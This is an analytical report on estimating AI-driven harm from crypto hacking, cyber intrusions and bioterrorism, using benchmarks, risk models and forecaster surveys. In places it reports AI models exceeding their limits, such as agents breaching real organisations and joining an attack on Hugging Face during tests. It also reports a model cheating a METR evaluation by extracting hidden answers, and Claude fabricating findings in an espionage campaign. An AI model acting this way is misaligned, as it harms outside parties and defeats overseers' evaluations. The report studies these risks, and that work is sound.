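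TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) attributes 125 of the 207 hacks, but only a small share of the losses, to contract flaws. Compromised keys, credentials and other infrastructure accounted for about 15% of the hacks and 76% of the losses. Hacken (2026) attributes about 11% of losses in the second quarter of 2026 to contract flaws, almost the same as the 10% that Hacken (2025) reported for most of the previous year. CertiK (2026) counts $151.6 million lost through code flaws in the first half of 2026. Its 2025 figures, reported in Cointelegraph's *Crypto hack losses down 37% in Q3 as tactics shift to wallets*, were $272 million for the second quarter and $78 million for the third.

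The number of attacks did rise, by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.7 in a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that the security firm Blockaid recorded 18 incidents in January 2026 and 57 in June. At that rate, attacks double about every three months, but this estimate uses only the first and last months of a short series. Coin Insider's *Crypto Hack Losses Fall 95.9% to $268.8 Million in November* reports that another firm, PeckShield, counted 56 major incidents in October and 64 in November. The firms may not count the same things, but their figures don't suggest that the number of attacks kept doubling after June.

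More thefts with less money in each is roughly what one would expect if AI had made small targets worth attacking, but there are other explanations. TRM Labs points to the growing number of contracts and tokens available to attack. Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year* (2026) notes that AI also helps researchers spot thefts they would once have missed, so part of the increase may come from better detection. None of these counts separates thefts committed with AI from the rest.

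The records would also miss nearly all of the small thefts that the scan of new contracts would lead us to expect. TRM Labs puts the median loss at about $219,000, and Protos' own tracker generally ignores anything below $100,000. A thief who made $1,847 at a time, thousands of times, might barely show up.

Flat losses don't prove the simulated gains were unreal, either. The benchmark consists of thefts people had already committed. An AI model that can repeat them adds to total losses only if it also finds contracts that human thieves would have missed, or exploits contracts before they do. Developers also restrict what their models will do for customers, and Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release. Contract owners can run the same models on their own code before a thief does.

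On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, nearly three-quarters of all recorded losses in the year up to then. Binance said the thieves had used fake job interviews and one of its own internal AI tools (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*). Frances reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis tied the theft to the North Korean group behind the largest theft of 2025. Xiao and colleagues had reasonably excluded thefts by deception from their benchmark, since their agents couldn't attempt them. A forecaster who followed only the benchmark would have been tracking the kinds of theft that account for about a tenth of the losses.

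### From simulations to real systems

There is a case for taking the trend seriously even without relying on cryptocurrency losses. Over the past year, several kinds of evidence have more closely linked what models do in tests to what attackers do to real systems.

Two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, test whether a model can turn a known flaw in widely used software into a working attack. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained full control of the targeted program for 21 of 41 flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. Cheng and colleagues report that no other model did this even once under the same conditions. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks within two hours, while its predecessor Opus 4.6, released a few months earlier, succeeded on 15, a tenfold difference. Cheng and colleagues work for the company that makes both models, but the academics who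 created ExploitBench checked its results. ExploitGym's main runs had some of the usual defences switched off, so its success rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve.

An attack that works in a test is still not a finished product. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) argues that a bug, a demonstration of it and a dependable chain of attacks are different goods with different prices, and that cheaper AI work doesn't reduce the price of a dependable chain to the cost of running a model. Dependability matters because an attacker may get only one try. Mythos Preview gave some cause for concern here, because for one of the browser flaws it produced an attack that worked almost every time, while the publicly known ones were unreliable.

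The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network tests a whole operation. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten in an earlier round. If nothing had improved between the two rounds, a gain that large would still occur by chance about one time in five, so the rise from zero successes before 2026 is much stronger evidence of improvement than the rise from three to six. The network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The result therefore applies to poorly defended networks, of which there are many, but doesn't show how a model would do against a company that monitors its network.

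Real operations provide some of the evidence that the simulation lacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at a few decisions. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes overstated its findings or made things up, so even these skilled attackers had to check its claims, which is the checking cost in the formula for cost per success. The account comes from Anthropic alone, and it doesn't say what the campaign cost or what the same people could have done without AI.

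In 2026, AI developers' own agents got into real systems without anyone intending it. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a hacking-skills test at OpenAI in July. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

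These incidents show that AI agents can break into real targets as well as practice ones, which answers one sceptical objection. They give little support to claims that AI makes theft ten or a hundred times cheaper. Nobody has published how many real targets the agents tried and failed to enter, so we can't calculate a success rate, and a developer running hundreds of agents on its own machines pays a different amount than a criminal would. Cheng and colleagues expected in May 2026 that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months. Once they are, repeating the 2,849-contract scan, with the full bill and every failure counted, would give better evidence of what theft costs than adding another point to the 1.3-month line.

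## Working out what a cheaper capability means for expected harm

In early 2026, cryptocurrency thieves made more attacks than a year earlier but took less money. Attacks and losses can move in opposite directions because harm depends on how many people can cause it, whether they want to, whether they try, whether anyone stops them, and how serious the consequences are. If AI makes ten times as many people capable of an attack, expected harm (the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability) grows tenfold only if, in all these other respects, the newcomers resemble the people who were already capable.

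Records of thefts at least show the losses. Nobody is known to have caused an epidemic deliberately, so any estimate of that risk has to come from a model.

### Six numbers multiplied together

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built such a model for GovAI, a non-profit research organisation. It covers a single threat, in which one person, or up to five people whom no organisation or state directs, makes a virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model multiplies six inputs:

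$$\text{expected deaths a year} = A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D$$

*A* is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment, which costs roughly $10,000 to $100,000. *L* is the share of them who could make a virus such as influenza in a working laboratory. *O* is the share of those who would also get past obstacles outside the laboratory, such as screening by DNA suppliers and detection by the police. *R* is the chance that such a person would spend at least a month of a given year trying to make a virus as a weapon. *E* is the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and *D* is the number of deaths if it does.

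The main scenario assumes that AI passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it raises by ten percentage points the share of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5. The scenario includes no new safeguards. It is hypothetical, since the Active Site trial found no such gain in the laboratory with 2025 models.

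The table gives the inputs that differ between groups, with an arrow where the scenario changes them.

| Input | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*: people with the money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| *L*: share able to make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| *O*: share of those who get past outside obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| *R*: would-be attackers per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

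For every group, *E* is 20% and *D* is 2.5 million, with or without AI. The published tables label *O* as the share who would "still be caught or otherwise stopped", but the text defines it as the share who succeed, and only that definition gives totals close to the published ones. *O* stays the same in the scenario even though AI helps with planning, because Righetti assumes that people who needed AI in the laboratory would be less capable on average, and that this roughly cancels the help.

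The evidence is much better for some inputs than for others. Data on degrees and wealth support *A*, and records of natural epidemics support *D*. *L* rests mostly on the judgement of experts, who disagree strongly. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought even a PhD biologist would struggle outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online courses. *E* combines three judgements: a 40% chance that any known design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker would pick one that could, and an 80% chance that it would then spread. Their product is 16%, which the model rounds up.

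Lower costs can change several terms in this formula. Cheaper equipment raises *A*, but an assumed 30% or so of the third group could already afford the equipment, so making it free would multiply the number who could by at most 3.3. Cheaper expertise raises *L*. Saving time does too, because few people persist. Of those who would spend a month on such a project, an assumed 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. Forecasters' estimates imply that 63% of STEM graduates' current chance of success comes from people who would keep going for at least a year. AI that made success possible within three to six months would therefore help far more people than AI that helped only the most persistent.

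### Eleven times the people, seven times the risk

In the main scenario, the number of people able to make the virus and get past the outside obstacles rises 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly probability of an epidemic rises sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, as do expected deaths, from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

Multiplying the rounded inputs for each group shows where the two factors differ. In the next table, a "capable attempt" is an attempt by somebody who can make the virus and get past the obstacles.

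| Group | Able today | Able with AI | Capable attempts per 1,000 years today | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 20,000 | 40,000 | 6.0 | 12.1 |
| STEM graduates | 52,000 | 572,000 | 1.6 | 34.3 |
| Others | 52,000 | 520,000 | 0.5 | 10.4 |
| Total | 124,000 | 1,132,000 | 8.1 | 56.8 |

Biology PhDs are only a sixth of the people who can do the task today, but they account for about three-quarters of the capable attempts, because in the model they are at least ten times as likely to try as anyone else. AI only doubles the number of biology PhDs who can do it. Nearly all the newly able people come from groups that are less likely to try, so the number of capable attempts grows more slowly than the number of able people.

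The scenario also assumes that everyone without a PhD becomes twice as likely to try. Righetti reasons that more people might attempt something once they know AI has greatly improved their chances. Without this assumption, the gap would be wider, because capable attempts would rise only by a factor of 4.2, to about 34 per 1,000 years, instead of sevenfold. Neither of the scenario's two tests would measure this change in motive, though it accounts for a good part of the increase.

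The effects of ability and willingness also multiply. When Righetti raised only the STEM graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. Raising only their rate of trying, to one per million, gave a figure below 33,000. Making both changes gave a figure above 100,000.

### What the totals mean

The rounded inputs don't reproduce the published totals. They give 124,000 able people today instead of 89,000, and 0.15% of 2.5 million deaths is 3,750, not 2,000. The published totals are medians from 100,000 simulations, each of which drew every input at random from a range. When the ranges are wide and lopsided, the median of a product usually differs from the product of the typical values. The report also prints three different values of *O* for people without a PhD: 33% in the summary, 26% in the results and 50% in one passage of the text. The interactive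 version of the model is therefore better than the printed table for testing a different assumption.

The median can understate expected harm, which is the mean. In the AI scenario, 90% of the simulated results lie between about 1,200 and 305,000 deaths a year. If they follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the mean is about four times the median, or nearly 60,000 deaths a year. Anyone weighing the cost of a safeguard against the deaths it might prevent needs the mean, because it gives rare, very bad outcomes their full weight. Without AI, the mean would also be about four times the median, so the ratio between the two scenarios would still be about seven.

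The yearly probability ranges from 0.02% to 1.4% today and from 0.15% to 12.75% with AI. If the scenario's assumptions hold, the ratio between the two results is less uncertain than either figure alone, because both calculations use the same uncertain chance that a release starts an epidemic, and an error in that chance would move both results in the same direction. The overlap between the ranges therefore doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

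Eleven reviewers gave their own estimates for the model. Six were specialists, including the weapons scholar Kathleen Vogel, and five were superforecasters, people with a strong measured record in forecasting tournaments. The reviewers' median probability of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. The web page for GovAI's report, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, presents these two probabilities as the author's own conclusion, so two versions of the headline figure are in circulation.

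Taken alone, the specialists expected smaller effects further along the chain. Their median estimates were a 4.7-fold rise in the number of able people, a threefold rise in the probability of an epidemic, and a 1.4-fold rise in expected deaths. Each figure is a separate median, so the three need not be consistent with each other. The reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning first, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Even so, some pairs of reviewers gave 90% ranges for the same input that didn't overlap.

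### What surveys of forecasters add

Another approach is to ask many people to estimate the final probability directly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again assuming AI had reached certain capabilities. The median expert initially gave 0.3%, and gave 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

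According to the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, AI had already passed that level, which the median respondent had not expected until after 2030. This doesn't establish that experts now put the yearly risk at 1.5%, because people who thought the result was years away may have taken its early arrival as a sign of much faster AI progress in general, and raised their forecasts for that reason as well.

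A later survey supports this caution. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe forecasts by 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, collected after OpenAI's o3 had matched the top virologists. The median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the forecasters were different people and the event was slightly broader (100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage).

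Parry and colleagues also asked what a repeat of the Active Site trial with newer models would imply. For a result in which 25% of novices with AI and 5% of those without it completed the core tasks, a fivefold uplift, the median forecast rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. For a result in which half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. The respondents didn't expect either result soon. After they saw the real trial's outcome, their median forecast of the AI group's success rate was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

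| Source | Assumed change in ability | Change in yearly risk | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 11 times as many able people | 0.15% → 1.05% | 0.85 |
| Righetti's specialist reviewers | 4.7 times as many able people | 0.2% → 0.6% | 0.5 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI matches a top team of virologists | 0.3% → 1.5% | 0.7 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Half of non-experts can make influenza | 0.3% → 1.25% | 0.6 |
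| Parry and colleagues | Trial success rises from 5% to 25% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0.4 |
| Parry and colleagues | Trial success rises from 5% to 50% | 0.3% → 1.3% | 0.6 |

In every row that gives a number for the change in ability, risk grows by a smaller factor than ability does, and no row shows a tenfold rise in risk. But the estimates agree less than this suggests. If half of all STEM graduates could make influenza and nothing else changed, Righetti's rounded inputs would give a tenfold rise in risk, while the surveyed experts expected only about a fourfold rise if half of non-experts could do so.

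The two measure different risks, which may explain part of the gap. Parry and colleagues count accidental releases as human-caused, and their question isn't limited to people acting alone. Risk from professional laboratories or states wouldn't grow just because novices became more skilled. Suppose laboratories and states account for 0.2 percentage points of a 0.3% risk. A tenfold rise in the remaining 0.1 points would bring the total to 1.2%, a fourfold increase. The surveyed experts may also think that novices are very unlikely to try, or that obstacles outside the laboratory would stop most of them.

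Safeguards change these forecasts about as much as capabilities do. In the scenario where half of non-experts can make influenza, the median expert's forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% with two sets of measures in place, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase. In the first set, developers keep the weights of leading models private and prevent users from getting around their refusals. In the second, major economies require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The first set looks difficult to achieve, since open-weight models have been only months behind the best closed ones on general capability. Screening doesn't depend on who controls the model. It lowers *O* in the formula, and cutting the share who get through from 26% to 2.6% would cancel a tenfold increase in the number of people able to make a virus.

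### From a few hundred people to hundreds of millions

The AI Frontiers commentary inferred "orders of magnitude" more risk from a roughly millionfold rise in the number of people with expert virology skills. We can use Righetti's inputs to estimate how such a rise would affect the number of attempts, because the model already includes 220 million people who could afford the equipment.

If AI made all of them able to make the virus and changed nothing else, the number of able people, after accounting for the outside obstacles, would rise from 124,000 to about 57 million, or 460-fold. Capable attempts would rise from 8 per 1,000 years to about 700, or 87-fold. If AI also removed every outside obstacle, capable attempts would rise about 330-fold, or 2.5 orders of magnitude, which is the most that ability alone can add in this model.

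An increase of "orders of magnitude" is therefore possible, but only if the AI works for practically everyone who tries. The commentary described models that were public in April 2025, and even the far stronger AI in the main scenario raises the risk only sevenfold. When experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute considered a result on the same virology benchmark that the commentary relies on, their median forecast rose fivefold.

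Most of the difference comes from how many people could make the virus without AI. If only 300 could today, and they were as likely to try as the model's biology PhDs, they would make about one attempt every 11,000 years. Two hundred million able people, at the lowest rate in the model, would make about two a year, more than 10,000 times as many. The model instead starts with 89,000 people who can already make the virus. The starting number is a central disagreement, and a low estimate implies less risk today and a larger contribution from AI.

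The argument also holds only if access to a chatbot amounts to having the skill, the new people can pay for a laboratory and avoid detection, and they are about as willing to attack as virologists are. The virologists' clean record is almost no evidence about the relevant rate of attempts. If none of 300 people tried in 50 years, the true rate could still be as high as one attempt per 5,000 people a year, hundreds of times the highest rate in the model.

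### Experts, groups and states

Righetti chose people acting alone partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to help. The results may therefore be a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI at that level. A smaller relative gain for actors who are already capable could add more harm than a larger gain for people who are not, as with experts and novices.

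Groups can also use weapons that a lone attacker can't. A 1993 US government study estimated that a large anthrax attack on Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, and Righetti thinks it plausible that only a group with moderate resources could carry one out. Groups and lone attackers also differ in their motives. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, possibly because an epidemic would also kill their own supporters. Somebody acting alone has fewer allies to protect. Groups may therefore use their greater ability on attacks that don't spread, so a forecaster can't account for them just by raising the success rate in the epidemic model.

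Chan and colleagues expect states to gain less from AI in relative terms because they start from a high level. But they point out that modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms when states combine them with specialist staff, private data and advanced laboratories. They treat insiders at legitimate institutions as a separate problem. An insider already has authorised access and can bypass monitoring, so a model's refusals offer less protection.

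A state would probably gain more from being able to make something that nobody could make before than from cheaper expertise. Estimates of past spending on biological weapons run from about $30 million in South Africa to $35 billion in the Soviet Union. For a program with a budget near the top of that range, saving money on expert advice would change little.

Righetti's second scenario shows how large that effect can be, though it still concerns people acting alone. In it, AI also helps to find more dangerous viruses. The number of capable people stays at 981,000, and the yearly probability of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%. But expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, because deaths per epidemic rise from 2.5 million to 10 million. The specialist reviewers' median estimate rose more steeply, from 7,000 to 68,000. Trials that count how many novices succeed would not detect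 this increase.

### Whether to put numbers on such rare events

Some researchers think the evidence is too thin for estimates like these. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the published work and found it young, often speculative, or limited in its methods and transparency. It concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate risk, and that researchers first needed a sound account of how AI would increase the danger and a reliable way to test it. The later laboratory trials answer part of that criticism, but they don't help estimate how often people would try. Even the model's own 90% ranges for that rate span a factor of 100.

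The public record is a poor guide to how often people try. About eight ricin incidents have become public in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti they thought more than ten people a year intended to use ricin, which is at least 30 times as many. An error that large in the rate of trying would exceed the entire effect of AI in the main scenario.

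Observing how often epidemics occur won't reveal such an error quickly. If the yearly probability of an epidemic is 0.15%, the chance of 20 years without one is 97%. If it is 1.05%, the chance is still 81%. It would take about 250 years without an epidemic before the evidence favoured the lower figure by ten to one.

Disagreement also tends to grow as the event becomes rarer. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports forecasts from a 2022 tournament. For a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen, the median superforecaster gave 0.8% and the median biorisk expert 3%. For human extinction from the same cause, they gave 0.01% and 1%, a hundredfold difference. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the first-round forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, so a median of 0.3% can suggest a consensus that doesn't exist.

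The main argument for giving numbers is that people who refuse to do so still have to decide how much to spend on safeguards, and their decision implies a view of the risk that nobody can inspect. Writing down the inputs shows where two people disagree and can help them respond to evidence. After Parry and colleagues showed respondents the trial's results and one another's forecasts, the range of forecasts narrowed considerably and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Some of that narrowing may be conformity rather than a response to the trial.

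How precise an estimate must be depends on the decision. Righetti values a prevented death at about $8.75 million, based on US government guidance. At that value, the 12,000 extra deaths a year in the main scenario amount to about $105 billion in harm. A safeguard that cost $1 billion a year would pay for itself by removing 1% of that harm. If the model overstated the harm tenfold, the safeguard would have to remove about 10%, still far less than the nine-tenths that the surveyed experts expected from their package of measures. But for a measure costing $50 billion a year, the same error would make it seem worthwhile when it wasn't.

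## Checking past forecasts and recording a new one

Nobody will be able to check the surveyed probabilities of an epidemic soon, because the event is so rare. But many of the people who gave them also predicted test scores or trial results, and some of those outcomes are now known. The forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks and overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory.

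### Too slow on benchmarks

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the experts and superforecasters in its epidemic survey when AI would outscore the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most expected this after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, OpenAI's o3 had matched a top team. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the average for virologists working alone. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached another of the survey's milestones, giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats. Most experts had expected the milestones between 2030 and 2040.

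A second panel also underestimated the pace of progress. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

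Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling about every seven months. That is close to METR's trend since 2019, but horizons had been growing much faster since 2024. A METR researcher describes a similar miss in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. When the researcher made forecasts for 2026, the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, the researcher's forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". METR's estimate for Mythos Preview in May was at least 16 hours.

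The experts' and superforecasters' medians may already have been exceeded, depending on the source. METR's figure of 3 hours 6 minutes is 18 minutes below one and 24 minutes below the other, but Naam puts the same model at about 4 hours, above both. Either way, both medians are very likely too low. For the higher one, 3.5 hours, to be right, growth after May would have had to slow to one doubling in nearly four years. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon grew at that rate, it would reach about 14 hours by the end of December.

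### Too high on the laboratory trial

Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of the novices in the Active Site trial would complete the core tasks. The table compares their median forecasts with the team's planning assumptions and the trial's result.

| Who forecast | People | Internet only | With AI | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
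| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Active Site's team | | 19% | 40% | 2.1 |
| Actual result | | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Chance can't explain why the forecasts for the AI group were too high. If the true success rate were 27%, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would be about one in 300. The overall forecast of 12% for the internet group may have been accurate, since a true rate of 12% would produce a result as low as the actual one about one time in eleven.

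How wrong the forecasters were about the benefit of AI depends on the measure. They expected a gain of 15 percentage points, while the trial's 95% interval runs from about −10 to +7, which excludes their forecast, the virologists' 10 points and, narrowly, the superforecasters' eight. But the interval for the risk ratio runs up to 2.62, so it includes every ratio in the table.

The virologists' success rates were the highest and the furthest from the result, but their ratio was the closest to it. Parry and colleagues say the superforecasters were the most accurate group, but the samples are small. With 17 virologists, the median is one person's answer. The difference between the virologists and everyone else on the AI group had a p-value of 0.065, and the evidence that the superforecasters differed from the experts was weaker still (p-values of 0.24 for the AI group and 0.73 for the internet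 group). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the groups kept the same order in more than three-quarters of the samples. The forecasts also concern only one trial, so they are weak evidence that one kind of forecaster is better at predicting uplift.

Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate effects in social science experiments. But in the laboratory, the internet group did much better at growing cells than the team had expected. The team had thought this task would be hard for novices because it relies on tacit knowledge.

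Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results. For the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Among the 15 people whose trial forecasts had been most accurate, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Respondents cut their forecasts of novices' ability to make a virus by more than their forecasts of an outbreak, which is reasonable because an outbreak also depends on other things.

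Forecasters expected slower progress than AI made on two benchmarks, and they overestimated uplift in one trial. They made the trial forecasts after o3's virology score came out, so they may have overestimated how much that skill would help novices. Even a perfect forecast of the score would not have shown how much a novice could do with the model's help, so uplift needs a separate forecast. One trial is also not a good reason to halve every uplift forecast, since AI raised novices' odds of a correct answer about fourfold in Zhang and colleagues' computer-based tasks.

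The forecasters also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate is 7% in 2026 (middle half of forecasts 6% to 7.5%) and 11% in 2030 (middle half 8% to 15%). The narrow 2026 range shows that the forecasters agree with one another, but the result could easily fall outside it. With 77 people in the group, only exactly five successes would give a rate within that range, and if the true rate were 7%, that would happen less than one time in five. The 2030 figure looks low, given how many of the 2025 models' mistakes were in planning rather than manual work, but the same reasoning would have produced too high a forecast last time.

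### Writing a forecast down

A forecaster answers the same questions that make a claim testable, then records the source that will settle the forecast and a probability for each range of outcomes. In the harmless, invented example below, people who can't program build a small web page.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Build a web page that converts recipe quantities and passes 20 fixed checks |
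| Quantity | Cost per success without AI, divided by cost per success with AI, counting AI use and working time at $20 an hour |
| Population | Adults who have never programmed |
| Baseline | Similar adults with the internet and ordinary software, but no AI |
| Success rate | At least half of the people with AI pass every check within eight hours; otherwise the result counts as under 2-fold |
| Date | 31 December 2027 |
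| Source that will settle it | The first published randomised trial with at least 100 people in each group; if none appears by the date, the forecast is void |
| Probability of under 2-fold | 15% |
| Probability of 2-fold to 10-fold | 50% |
| Probability of 10-fold to 100-fold | 30% |
| Probability of over 100-fold | 5% |

The four probabilities must add up to 100%. They are more informative than "about tenfold" because they show that this forecaster thinks a tenfold saving is possible (35%) but not likely. The bands are wide enough that the usual disagreements about wages or token prices will rarely change which band a result falls in.

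The source entry prevents disputes like the one Mythos Preview's two published horizons could cause. The forecaster should also specify there which version of a test counts and what happens if the test breaks. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than for any public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A forecast about that model's horizon would have had no agreed answer unless the forecaster had said in advance how to count such runs. The web page example needs a similar rule, because the ratio is infinite if nobody succeeds without AI. The forecaster could agree to count one success in that case, which would give a finite lower estimate.

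### Scoring it

The Brier score measures how far the probabilities were from what happened:

$$B = \sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the forecaster assigned to band *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if that band turned out to be right and 0 otherwise. With several bands, the score runs from 0 (all the probability on the right band) to 2 (all of it on a single wrong band).

Suppose a trial appears in 2027. Without AI, 12 of 100 people succeed and an attempt costs $150 on average, so each success costs $1,250. With AI, 80 of 100 succeed and an attempt costs $62, so each success costs $77.50. The task has become 16 times cheaper, which is in the third band. The forecast's score is:

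$$0.15^2 + 0.50^2 + (0.30 - 1)^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.765$$

The table compares it with three other forecasts and shows what each would have scored if the answer had been sixfold.

| Forecast | Under 2 | 2 to 10 | 10 to 100 | Over 100 | Score if 16-fold | Score if sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 15% | 50% | 30% | 5% | 0.765 | 0.365 |
| A confident sceptic | 70% | 25% | 4% | 1% | 1.474 | 1.054 |
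| An alarmed forecaster | 5% | 15% | 40% | 40% | 0.545 | 1.045 |
| No opinion | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.750 | 0.750 |

If the result is 16-fold, the example forecast scores slightly worse than having no opinion. That doesn't make it a bad forecast, because even if its probabilities were exactly right, it would average 0.635 over many such questions and could do better or worse on any one of them. The score also ignores how far apart the bands are. If one person gave 70% to "2 to 10", another gave 70% to "under 2", and both gave the remaining 30% to the correct band, they would get the same score, although the first was closer. A variant, the ranked probability score, adds up the probabilities from the lowest band upward before comparing them with the result, so the closer forecast gets a better score.

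Yes-or-no questions usually get a simpler version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, in which a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, by the forecasting company Good Judgment, explains that the Forecasting Research Institute converts this score to a Brier Index, where always forecasting 50% earns 50% and perfect foresight earns 100%. It also points out that only a fraction of the questions on ForecastBench, which compares AI and human forecasters, have answers so far, and that those are mostly the shortest-term ones. A good record on such questions is limited evidence about the accuracy of someone's forecasts for 2030.

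Brier scores are almost useless for judging forecasts of epidemics. After a year without one, a forecast of 0.3% scores 0.000009 and a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009, so both look nearly perfect even though one forecast is ten times the other. Forecasts of trial results, costs and dates are better to score because their outcomes are known often enough to show who is usually right.

### What should change an estimate

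An observation should change an estimate only if it's more likely under some answers than others. Suppose a small pilot of the web page task finds that most people with AI finish within two hours. The forecaster thinks this result had a 10% chance if the true saving is under 2-fold, 30% if it's between 2-fold and 10-fold, and 60% in either higher band. Multiplying each band's earlier probability by the chance of the result in that band, then rescaling to add up to 100%, gives 4%, 40%, 48% and 8%. The probability of at least a tenfold saving rises from 35% to 56%.

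For dangerous tasks, these observations would justify a real change:

| Part of the claim | Should raise the estimate | Should lower the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Help for novices | A laboratory trial with newer models in which the AI group clearly does better | A much larger trial with newer models that finds no gain |
| Cost per success | A large measured drop that counts failures, labour and checking | Flat success on real work while benchmark scores rise |
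| Bottleneck steps | People with ordinary equipment get past a step that used to stop them | Newer models leave people stuck at the same step |
| Access | An open-weight model can do the task | Safeguards hold against outside testers, and no open-weight model can do the task |
| Real attacks | Investigators find that AI supplied a skill the attackers lacked | Investigators find that attackers tried AI and it did not help them |

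A forecast should change little after another record on a benchmark where models already beat the experts, or after another year without an attack. A cut in token prices matters only for tasks where AI use is a large part of the cost.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides the kind of field data that ought to change an estimate. From March to October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. If an attempt cost the same throughout, each success became 2.7 times cheaper in seven months (0.43 orders of magnitude). But success rates varied widely by kind of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A forecaster interested in one kind of work therefore shouldn't adjust the estimate by the average.

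METR's November update also tested work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results give reason to expect less from AI than the time horizon trend suggests on a dangerous project that depends on choosing a research direction. They matter much less for an intrusion where the program can detect immediately whether it has gained access.

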